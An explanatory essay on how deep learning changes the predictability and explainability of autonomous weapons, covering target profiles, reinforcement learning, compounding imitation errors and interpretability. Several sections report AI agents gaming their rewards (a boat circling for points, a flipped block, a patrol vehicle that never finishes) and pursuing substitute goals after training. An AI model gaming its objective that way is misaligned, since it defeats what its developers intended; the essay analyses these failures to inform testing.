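# Deep learning in weapon systems: how learned behaviour differs from programmed behaviour, and why it is hard to explain and predict

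## From written rules to learned behaviour

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly against incoming missiles and aircraft, and engineers wrote the rules for how they react in advance. With deep learning, engineers instead fit a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts, to examples. The fitted network then determines what the weapon recognises as a target or how it moves, without anyone having written that behaviour down. People who have to test, use or judge such a weapon therefore want to know how well they can predict what it will do and explain why it did it.

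Weapon systems have long relied mainly on written rules. Chakour (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, a survey for the US Department of Defense, describes conventional American weapons as mostly automated systems that rely on preprogrammed rules. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, call such software "first wave" AI and note that airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants also depend on it. They judge that it often improves reliability in predictable settings but often does badly in novel ones, because it can only follow the rules it has. Much of the interest in systems that learn comes from this weakness in novel settings.

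### Sensing, deciding and acting

A machine that acts by itself in the physical world repeats a cycle. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides this cycle into sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors gather data, and software turns the data into usable information, such as an object's position and speed. A control system uses this information to choose an action, which motors, fins or a firing mechanism carry out. The action usually changes the scene, or the machine's place in it, so the next round of sensing starts from a different situation. Engineers call this a closed loop.

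The middle step can be very simple. SIPRI's example is a landmine, which has a single rule to detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. Close-in guns on warships, the last defence against incoming missiles, are an early example of automation at sea. Development of one such gun, the Russian AK-630M, began in 1963, and it entered service in 1979, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the general logic of existing air defence systems in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Sensors detect an incoming object, and the software fires the weapon if the object's speed is within a certain range and its path matches a specific trajectory.

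Those conditions make up a target profile, the set of sensor readings or features that a weapon treats as a target. For some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and dive on it, the profile is a radar's radio-frequency signature, stored before launch. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* lists the Harpy, the Harop and the Chien Hsiang among these radar-seeking weapons.

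Hand-written software does not have to react so directly. SIPRI calls control systems "deliberative" if they combine a goal, a model of how the world behaves and a procedure for comparing possible actions. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that people chose beforehand, and no engineer has to list that route in advance. Weapons could therefore behave flexibly before they used machine learning. This kind of software is still a "rule-based system", like the landmine, because people wrote the goal, the model and the search procedure, and other people can read them.

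### One sentry, three methods

Suppose an engineer has to build an automated sentry for the fence of a remote depot. It must use a heat-sensitive camera to sort whatever crosses the fence into persons, vehicles and animals. This example leaves aside whether the sentry then raises an alarm or fires, because the sorting alone is difficult.

With written rules, the programmer might have the sentry report a vehicle if the warm patch in the picture is more than three metres long, a person if the patch is shorter than that and taller than it is wide, and an animal otherwise. She needs little data, only a few measurements to help her choose the three-metre threshold. If the sentry makes a mistake, anyone with the code can find the line responsible. For example, it reports a person crawling under the fence as an animal because the second rule only recognises people who are taller than they are wide.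 A careful reader could have found this fault in the written rules before anyone built the sentry.

The engineer can also decide what to measure and leave it to data to settle how much each measurement counts. She picks two features, the ratio of height to width and the speed in metres per second, and collects some hundreds of crossings that people have labelled. A simple program called a classifier then finds the numbers that best separate the labelled persons from everything else. It might arrive at this:

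score = 2.0 × (height ÷ width) − 0.5 × speed − 2.0

A positive score means "person". Someone walking upright (ratio 2.5, speed 1.5) scores 2.25. A trotting deer (0.8 and 3) scores −1.9. The crawler (0.4 and 0.5) scores −1.45 and so again goes undetected. The engineer can trace this error to the shape term, which contributed only 0.8 points, against 5 for the walker. She did not choose the weights 2.0 and 0.5, but she knows that they multiply the ratio and the speed respectively.

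Template matching also follows written rules. SIPRI describes much target-detection software as looking for predefined patterns in sensor data and comparing them with examples in a computer's memory. According to SIPRI's summary of the 2017 survey, weapons have been able to acquire targets by themselves since the 1970s, but their performance drops rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Software that people can read may still perform poorly, and comparisons with learned systems should account for this.

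In deep learning, the engineer no longer chooses the measurements either. The network receives the picture itself, which is 10,000 brightness values if the picture is 100 pixels square. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each value by a separate number, called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, commonly after replacing a negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces one score each for person, vehicle and animal. If the first layer has 1,000 units, that layer alone has 10 million weights.

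Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds in a picture that someone has labelled, measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then moves to the next picture, repeating the process many thousands of times. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, explains that the layers build complex concepts out of simpler ones, such as a person out of corners and contours. He writes that this approach is useful because it is hard to express mathematically what distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and with a network engineers don't have to. He adds that the word "learning" can mislead, because the network is searching for statistical relationships in past data, which has nothing to do with how people learn.

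The engineer of the deep-learning sentry still sets the number of layers, the measure of error and the training procedure. She also chooses the training pictures, which is perhaps her most consequential decision. The network learns both the features and the weights from those pictures. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and the same software can rerun last night's picture and get the same answer. But no line in the file corresponds to "taller than wide". The network may well classify a crawling person correctly if the training pictures included people crawling, but it may also have learned to rely on something nobody intended. The ICRC warns that a classifier trained only on pictures of cats on chairs might identify cats only when they are on chairs, or label a picture of a chair as a cat. If every truck in the sentry's training pictures stood on the depot's gravel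 road, the network may partly rely on gravel to identify trucks, and a person could read every weight without noticing.

Boulanin uses the common phrase "black box" for this, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but find the computation in between difficult to understand. The phrase is slightly misleading, because anyone with the file can look inside. The difficulty is in interpreting the ten million numbers it contains.

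### Learning to recognise, learning to act, learning in use

So far the sentry has only learned to recognise. Its answer to one picture does not affect the next, and a person has supplied the correct label for every training picture. If the camera is mounted on a small driverless vehicle that patrols the fence, the machine must also decide how to act. It needs a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. An engineer could write the policy by hand ("drive clockwise; stop if something warm appears"). In reinforcement learning, she instead writes a reward, a number that stands in for what she wants, and a program searches by trial and error for a policy that maximises the total reward. The trials usually take place in simulation. No one labels the right move at each moment, and often no one knows what it is.

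Suppose the reward is one point for each crossing that the camera records, minus a small penalty for fuel use. A policy that parks the vehicle beside the staff entrance and records staff going out to lunch and coming back would score well. The ICRC cites a real case of the same kind, in which researchers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. The robot learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, with no foot contact at all, which fully met the stated goal. Someone who examined the reward closely enough might have guessed that such a solution existed, but could hardly have predicted which one training would find.

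A single machine can combine machine learning with written rules. The ICRC reported that in 2019, self-driving cars and other robots in real-world use generally relied on learning to process images and on traditional written rules to decide and steer. Readers therefore learn little about a weapon from the term "AI-enabled" unless they also know which of its functions use learning.

The remaining distinction is whether a system keeps learning after deployment. According to the ICRC, most civilian developers stop training before they deploy a system, because combining the two phases leads to more errors. The result is a frozen model, a network whose weights no longer change in use. With continual learning, the weights keep changing in response to new data. The ICRC's example of what can follow is Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which users quickly led to make extremist remarks. If the sentry's model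 is frozen, the network at the fence in June is the one tested in March, including any faults, but if it keeps learning, the network in June was never tested in its current form. Discussions of "weapons that learn" often leave unclear whether the weapon keeps learning after deployment. Boulanin reserves the term "learning systems" for those that improve their performance over time through experience. On a strict reading, a frozen network no longer qualifies, even if it got its weights through training.

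### Acting alone does not require learning

Autonomy need not involve a high degree of machine intelligence, though people sometimes equate the two, and some official definitions have encouraged this. The British Ministry of Defence, in doctrine that SIPRI quotes from 2017, required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which excludes landmines. The American definition of 2012 requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the ICRC's is similar. These functional definitions are more useful here because they leave open how the software works.

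Under the functional definition, a weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning, or use machine learning without being autonomous. A mine, for example, goes off without a person choosing the target, but it has learned nothing. For more sophisticated weapons, the ICRC takes a rough count from SIPRI's survey, which found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC says the autonomous weapons in existence by 2019 generally used simple rule-based software to select and attack targets.

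In another 50 of the 154, automatic target recognition (software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data) only advised human operators, who decided whether to attack. Even a sophisticated deep network does not make the weapon autonomous when used in that role. Similarly, some medical networks flag a possible melanoma and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. In 2019 the ICRC found that armed forces were using learned image recognition in this advisory role, to sort pictures and video, not to trigger attacks.

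Little engineering separates a system that advises from one that acts. Some countries had by then acquired sentry weapons that picked out human targets by themselves but needed a person's authorisation to fire, and manufacturers had offered versions that did not need it. The network in both versions can be identical, down to its weights. The versions differ in whether a person must approve the network's output before the weapon fires, and in how much that person can do in the time available.

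### Unpredictable surroundings and unpredictable processes

If old and simple weapons can act alone, deep learning cannot be the only reason for unease about what weapons will do. In a working paper of 20 August 2019, the ICRC separates the worry about autonomy from the worry about deep learning. The ICRC, which wants states to agree limits on lethal autonomous weapons, submitted the paper to the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses these weapons under a UN arms convention. The paper is the summary of a longer ICRC report that Neil Davison of its Arms Unit prepared after a meeting with independent experts in June 2018.

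The paper distinguishes reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It defines a weapon as predictable in the broad sense if people know what outcome its use will have, and in the narrow sense if they know how it functions. The ICRC argues that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because something in their surroundings triggers them. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

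A landmine shows that a weapon can function predictably even when its user cannot predict its effects. It may be reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and predictable in the narrow sense that everyone knows how it works. Yet the soldier who buries it does not know whether a tank crew or a farmer will set it off, or in which year. The user of a radar-seeking munition faces similar uncertainty over a shorter period, not knowing which radar it will attack, where, or who will be nearby. Written rules do not prevent this uncertainty, as was clear when Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

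A frozen network normally performs the same multiplications in the same order every time, so identical input gives identical output. The ICRC should therefore treat the narrow sense more carefully when it says that with machine learning the process itself is unpredictable, which suggests erratic behaviour. Randomness is a separate property, and hand-written software can have it. SIPRI gives the example of robot vacuum cleaners that turn left or right at random when they meet an obstacle, and notes that designers of safety-critical systems, including weapons, rarely use such algorithms because of this randomness.

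The ICRC's point is better stated as a test of whether a person who has the complete sensor reading can predict what the machine will do. For the landmine, or the sentry with three rules, the person can work out the answer from the rules. For the deep network, the only dependable way to find out is to run it. Engineers can do that for any picture they have, but not for pictures they have failed to imagine, and a new picture's similarity to a familiar one doesn't guarantee that the network will treat it the same way. SIPRI cites an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a lion in a way invisible to the human eye, and the software relabelled it as a library.

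The two kinds of unpredictability also overlap in practice. The ICRC offers limits on task, area, duration and environment as a partial remedy for the first kind, but presents the risk from learned software as "inherent". The same limits should also help with the second kind, because a sentry that operates only at one floodlit gate meets fewer images unlike those in its training set. How much they help has to be tested. The ICRC calls the way a reinforcement learning algorithm will learn and then perform "entirely unpredictable", and compares it to a drop of water landing on an unknown mountain, which will end up in the lake below by a route nobody can predict. The comparison is more accurate than the word "entirely", because it allows that people can foresee roughly where the drop will end up. With a landmine, by contrast, they know the mechanism but not the result. Even when people can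 foresee roughly where a weapon's behaviour will end up, the harm may occur along the unpredictable route.

### Predicting without explaining, and explaining without predicting

Predictability, when the word is used alone, is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Explainability is how well they can say why it did what it did. The vocabulary is unsettled. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, and notes that people understand transparency in various ways. Article 36, a disarmament group, prefers the term "opacity", which it treats as a barrier to a user's understanding and therefore to predicting outcomes. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute,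 writes that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either of these demands without meeting the other.

If a vacuum cleaner of the type SIPRI describes keeps a record, its behaviour is explainable but still unpredictable. Its owner can look up why it turned left (it met a chair leg, and the random number came out below one half), but could not have predicted the turn even a second earlier with full knowledge of the program and the room. Similarly, investigators can completely explain a landmine explosion, but that explanation would not have helped anyone predict who the victim would be.

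The depot's sentry can also be predictable by any ordinary standard without being explainable. Suppose the frozen deep network has monitored the gate for a year, and the guards have learned from experience what it will report. Out of 10,000 crossings, they would have predicted all but a handful of its reports correctly. Yet neither they nor the engineer can do more than guess why it reports a vehicle when the delivery truck arrives. It might be responding to the wheels, the hot engine or the gravel.

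Because the guards can't explain the network's behaviour, they forecast it by extrapolating from its record, which covers one gate through one mild year. That record may be a poor guide once snow hides the gravel. Engineers call such a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use "distribution shift". With the three written rules, someone could have worked out in August how snow would change the outline of a warm patch. To find out how the network will respond, the engineer has to think of snow, find pictures of trucks in it, and run them through the network.

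## How a machine learns to act, and what theory predicts

A patrol vehicle's actions affect the pictures it receives. If it turns left because of one picture, its next ones will come from the left-hand side of the depot. The depot's fixed camera has no such influence, and much of what theory predicts about learned behaviour follows from this difference.

The fixed sentry got its weights through supervised learning, which looks for the weights that make the average error on a fixed set of examples as small as possible:

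average error = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of pictures, x₁ is the first picture, y₁ is its correct label, f(x₁) is the network's answer, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The examples exist before training starts, and a wrong answer to one has no effect on the others. The usual statistical guarantees assume that the pictures the network sees in use are drawn independently from the same source as the training pictures. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this assumption fails when a learned policy influences its own later inputs.

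In reinforcement learning, the program makes its own training examples by acting, and its objective is to maximise the expected total reward. A vehicle that never turns left gathers no data about what lies to the left, so the program must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one found so far.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as a list of six things, (S, A, T, I, R, γ). For the patrol vehicle they would be roughly these:

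- S is the set of states, such as every combination of position, speed and battery charge.
- A is the set of actions, such as turning, stopping or driving on.
- T gives the probability of each possible next state s′ when the vehicle takes action a in state s.
- I gives the probability of each starting state.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

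"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the vehicle got there. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. One trial produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a point received ten steps from now counts as about 0.6 of a point. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

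The Bellman equation breaks this long sum into one step and everything after it. Let Q(s, a) stand for the return that the vehicle can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × [average over next states s′ of max Q(s′, a′)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action a′ available in the next state, and T supplies the probabilities for the average. The program does not know the true values, so it starts with guesses. After each step it compares its guess with what just happened and makes a correction:

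new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old guess is 4, the vehicle receives 1 point, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the program calculates a target of 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 and moves its guess a tenth of the way from 4 to 10.5, which gives 4.65.

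If there are only a few states, the program can keep these guesses in a table. For camera pictures or flight data, a neural network computes them, and the same gap between 4 and 10.5 determines which way the weights shift. Because the 10.5 includes another of the program's guesses, which will change as training goes on, it is not a correct answer in the way that a label is. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, used a more elaborate update of this kind for simulated air combat.

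### Small errors in a closed loop

A policy that rarely makes a mistake can still do badly over a long run, because one mistake may lead to situations in which it makes more. Ross and Bagnell proved this for imitation learning, in which a network learns by supervised learning from recordings of an expert. Suppose that the network picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert met, that the task lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then

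cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Suppose a machine has an error rate of 0.1% per step (ε = 0.001) on a task of 500 steps, which at ten decisions a second lasts less than a minute. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it will have 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 bad steps on average. If it has the same error rate but never recovers, the first mistake and every step after it are bad. The chance that the first mistake has happened by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and adding this up over 500 steps gives an average of about 107 bad steps.

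The theorem's upper limit is higher still, at 500² × 0.001 = 250 bad steps, because ε is an average over the whole task and the mistakes may fall at the worst time. A policy that gets the first step wrong half the time and every later step right also has an average error rate of 0.1%. If a wrong first step ruins everything after it, the expected number of bad steps is half of 500, or 250. To judge a controller described as "99.9% accurate", one would also need to know when the errors happen and what follows them.

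Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that some problems reach the squared limit, and present a method that avoids it. The method lets the half-trained policy act, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each, and trains again on everything collected so far. If ε now measures errors in the situations the policy itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With a u of 20, the limit in the example falls from 250 to 10. The improvement depends on the task allowing recovery from mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, being able to question an expert during training is no better than plain copying.

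The problem is probably worse for machines that steer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions that vary smoothly, such as thrust and steering angle. It constructs problems in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system is stable and disturbances die out by themselves. In a simulation of one such problem, random control inputs eventually did better than the learned policies. The exponential growth result holds for smooth policies without elaborate randomness. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, and so can ordinary policies if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends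 both remedies, since a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Errors grow much more slowly when the machine chooses from a list, such as chess moves.

These theorems concern imitation, though people sometimes misapply them to all learned control. A policy trained by reinforcement learning encounters many of the consequences of its own mistakes during training, and it receives more reward if it recovers from them. Its errors should therefore compound less, as long as the simulator resembles the real world. Where the two differ, a first mistake may again lead to situations that the policy did not encounter in training.

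### Rewards that unwanted behaviour can earn

Suppose engineers want the patrol vehicle to finish its round. Finishing earns 10 points and ends the trial. An untrained policy almost never gets that far, so the engineers add 1 point for every step the vehicle spends near a checkpoint. Adding intermediate rewards like this is called reward shaping, and it is common when a policy would otherwise reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it.

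With a discount factor of 0.95, a vehicle that stays near the checkpoint forever collects 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, while finishing at once is worth 10. Staying for n steps and then finishing is worth 20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which rises with every extra step, so the best policy never finishes the round. Changing the discount factor, a seemingly technical setting, can reverse this result. At 0.85, staying forever is worth only about 6.7, so with the same rewards the best policy is to go home.

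Under this learning rule, the fault can stay hidden during training. Suppose the program has already learned that finishing is worth 10, and its estimate for staying starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try at staying moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 10.5. After 28 tries it is still just below 10, so a vehicle that takes the action with the highest estimate finishes its round. On the 29th try the estimate passes 10, and the vehicle stops finishing. Someone who inspected the vehicle just before then would have seen nothing wrong. Skalse and colleagues cite larger experiments in which the reward and the real performance rose together for a while, until the performance suddenly collapsed and the reward kept rising.

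The engineers can fix this small example. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that shaping can change the best policy unless it is "potential-based", which means that engineers give each state a score and reward only the change, calculated as γ times the new score minus the old one. If the checkpoint scores 1 and the end of the round scores 0, staying loses 0.05 points per step, or 1 point in total after discounting. Finishing also loses 1 point. Staying is now worth −1 and finishing is worth 9, so the vehicle finishes. This works because the engineers already had a correct reward for finishing and only wanted to speed up learning, and it would not help if they could not write down what they want.

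The best-known real case comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a machine or program that acts under a policy) that learned to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

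By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. They argue that a better learning algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The collection shows that this failure occurs across many tasks, but not how often, because nobody counts the projects in which it didn't occur. The closest thing to a rate in this literature comes from an experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, in which researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and the trained systems exploited them in five.

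Skalse and colleagues studied whether engineers could choose a simplified reward that is safe to maximise. They call two rewards "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards only cleaning the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, no such conflict arises. But the conflict returns if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on average, less than the 1 for cleaning only the attic, although it is worth almost twice as much to the owner.

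The general theorem covers all policies, including those that use chance. It shows that two rewards are safe from this conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. For a limited list of policies, mild conditions guarantee that some other safe reward exists, though it need not be a simpler version of the true one. Deep networks, however, do not choose from a short list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a similar impossibility for imperfect models of the world, which matters because training usually takes place in a simulator, and it finds no matching guarantee for limited lists. Both results are strict, since a single pair of policies that nobody would ever compare is enough to make a reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative.

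Recent experiments suggest that the problem persists in methods developed since 2016. In one test in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and the researchers planted a loophole worth 50 points for holding the tip still in one small region for 15 steps. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal the loophole, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it once the target in some episode happened to lie inside that region. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 first-hand accounts of learned behaviour that surprised the systems' makers, and argue that large models trained on internet data still show these failures, sometimes in a stronger form. They also include successes such as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that professionals first took for an operator's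 mistake. The same search finds both loopholes and good ideas that no person had, so engineers cannot simply train systems to stop surprising them.

Watching the behaviour may not reveal its cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, puts a small simulated agent in a grid with pits. When entering a pit earned a reward of 20, the best policy was to go straight in, and the agent learned to do so in all ten runs. When the reward was 5, the best policy was to avoid the pit, but a badly trained agent went in anyway. The two agents looked the same, and the researchers at first mistakenly blamed the second case on a faulty reward. They could tell the cases apart because the grid was small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, which no one can do for an air battle.

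### The right reward and the wrong goal

A frozen policy receives no reward in use and repeats whatever earned reward in training, so engineers who watch it in the simulator have a fair chance of noticing a fault such as a boat that circles in a lagoon. Another fault, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, can stay invisible throughout training. The reward is correct and the policy performs well in training, but when conditions change, it competently pursues a different goal.

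Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave early demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, their agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether it should follow the colour or the shape. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

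Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share needed varies between tasks. In two of their three maze tasks, standard training failed until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from its substitute, while the third needed about 1%. They also proved that rare examples may not be enough. If only one level in a hundred distinguishes the goals, a policy that fails completely in those levels loses at most 1% of the possible score, so training that stops within 1% of the best score can produce that policy.

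Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy. A second program searches for levels in which the policy does much worse than the best possible policy, and training then concentrates on those levels. In theory, an ideal version of this method rules out goal misgeneralisation in every situation the simulator can produce. In tests, practical versions usually helped, but one did worse than standard training in the most complex maze because the second program could not estimate the best possible score. The method also needs some levels to start from, and if the simulator cannot move the coin, searching its levels will not reveal the fault.

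### What the data leave open

The coin and the right-hand wall earned the agent the same points, so the training data did not determine which one it should pursue. Langosco and colleagues connect this to what D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification in 2020. Many networks can fit the same training data equally well, and the data do not show how those networks will differ in other situations.

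Even a network with only two weights can fit its training data perfectly in several ways that give different results on new pictures. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains a truck and x₂ be 1 if it contains gravel, with each being 0 otherwise. The sentry's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should be 1 for trucks and 0 for everything else. If every truck in the training set stands on gravel and no other picture contains gravel, any two weights that add up to 1 make no errors. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all qualify, but for a truck on snow they give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Training on more pictures of the same kind would not rule out the wrong pairs, and testing on pictures set aside from the same collection would not reveal the difference. The depot's real network has ten million weights in its first layer alone, so it has far more ways to fit its training data equally well.

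Chance partly determines which of the equally good networks an engineer gets. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, name the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of training rounds as factors that change the result. Networks trained independently on the same data can have similar average accuracy but make different mistakes. This makes it risky to assume that a retrained network will behave like the one it replaces, even if both score the same in tests.

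The differences do follow a pattern, though. Langosco and colleagues found the same substitute goals across training runs with different random starts, and they expect training to favour substitutes that are easier to learn or that give more frequent feedback. With enough experiments, engineers might learn which substitutes a given method tends to produce, which would let them make useful predictions without understanding the weights.

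### Why readable weights do not give readable reasons

Networks are hard to explain only partly because they have millions of parameters, the reason Leventi-Peetz and colleagues give. If an engineer swaps any two units in the first layer, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, the network gives exactly the same answers. The position of a weight therefore has no meaning, and the weight's effect depends on thousands of others. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, and a concept such as "truck" may be spread over many units.

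The engineer can explain exactly how the sentry's network responds to a single picture. Once she knows which units pass on their sums and which output zero, she can reduce the whole network to one weighted sum of the picture's 10,000 brightness values. But this formula has 10,000 terms, and it holds only for pictures that leave the same units at zero. The next picture may need a different formula, so she may learn little about tonight's decision from even a perfect explanation of last night's.

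Researchers often summarise such calculations as a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Langosco and colleagues made one for CoinRun, and it highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This was a useful hint, but it did not show what the agent was pursuing. To find out, they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The experiment showed that two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

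Interpretability researchers try to find human-readable steps inside trained networks, and they have made progress, mostly on language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published partial traces of how one of the company's models arrived at particular answers, including some intermediate steps that it had not written out. By their own estimate, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave less priority to a popular technique for splitting a network's activity into readable features, after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. Researchers can now see some of what happens inside a large network, but they have only partial explanations of selected cases, and predicting a network's behaviour requires some assurance about other cases too. It is even less clear how well these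 methods would work on networks that steer vehicles.

Practical advice for reinforcement learning is still mostly about monitoring a system's behaviour rather than inspecting its network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats reward hacking as an everyday engineering problem, recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the reward. Its example is a drone that collects reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. An engineer who plots battery charge can notice this fault without examining the network's weights.

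### Written programs also surprise people

Some engineers would object that none of this is special to learning. A program with thirty yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion combinations, too many for anyone to read. Large programs written by people regularly do things that their writers did not foresee. The research on reward hacking contains examples, because the simulators are written programs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. The people who wrote the physics code presumably did not know it allowed this. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. The scoring rule in CoastRunners was also a simple rule written by people.

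The objection is correct about prediction. Someone who can read every line of a large program may still not be able to foresee what it will do, and a network with four weights is easier to understand than a million lines of code. A fair comparison would therefore be between a learned controller and a written one that does the same job equally well, but for many recognition tasks no such written program exists.

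The objection is weaker for explanation and repair. When a written program fails, an investigator can usually trace the failure to particular lines, say what they were for, and fix them without changing most of the rest. Written code also has parts with stated purposes, which people can check separately and sometimes prove correct. An engineer can retrain a faulty network with added examples, but retraining changes many weights at once and may cause errors in cases the network used to get right.

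### What theory cannot measure

The theorems above show what can happen, but none of them estimates how often it happens in a real weapon. Ross and Bagnell's formula is an upper limit, and Simchowitz and colleagues construct hard cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal, but they do not prove that training will find such a policy.

Writers on weapons sometimes overlook this gap. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation to weapons and concludes that people cannot reliably control them. Its examples are hypothetical. In one, a system meant to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks. This is plausible because it is the CoastRunners fault with a different score. But the system would have to be still learning in use, or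 to have been rewarded in training for attacking any loud noise. If the fault came from training, testers would have seen it when they simulated a building site. The example is a good reason to run that test, but it is not evidence of how any existing weapon behaves.

To predict how a particular weapon will behave, engineers would need to know its error rate in the situations it meets, how quickly it recovers, and how much of its training distinguished the intended goal from likely substitutes. They can estimate the first two by running the machine, at least in conditions they can reproduce. They can estimate the third only for substitutes that someone has already thought of.

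## Experiments on recognising targets

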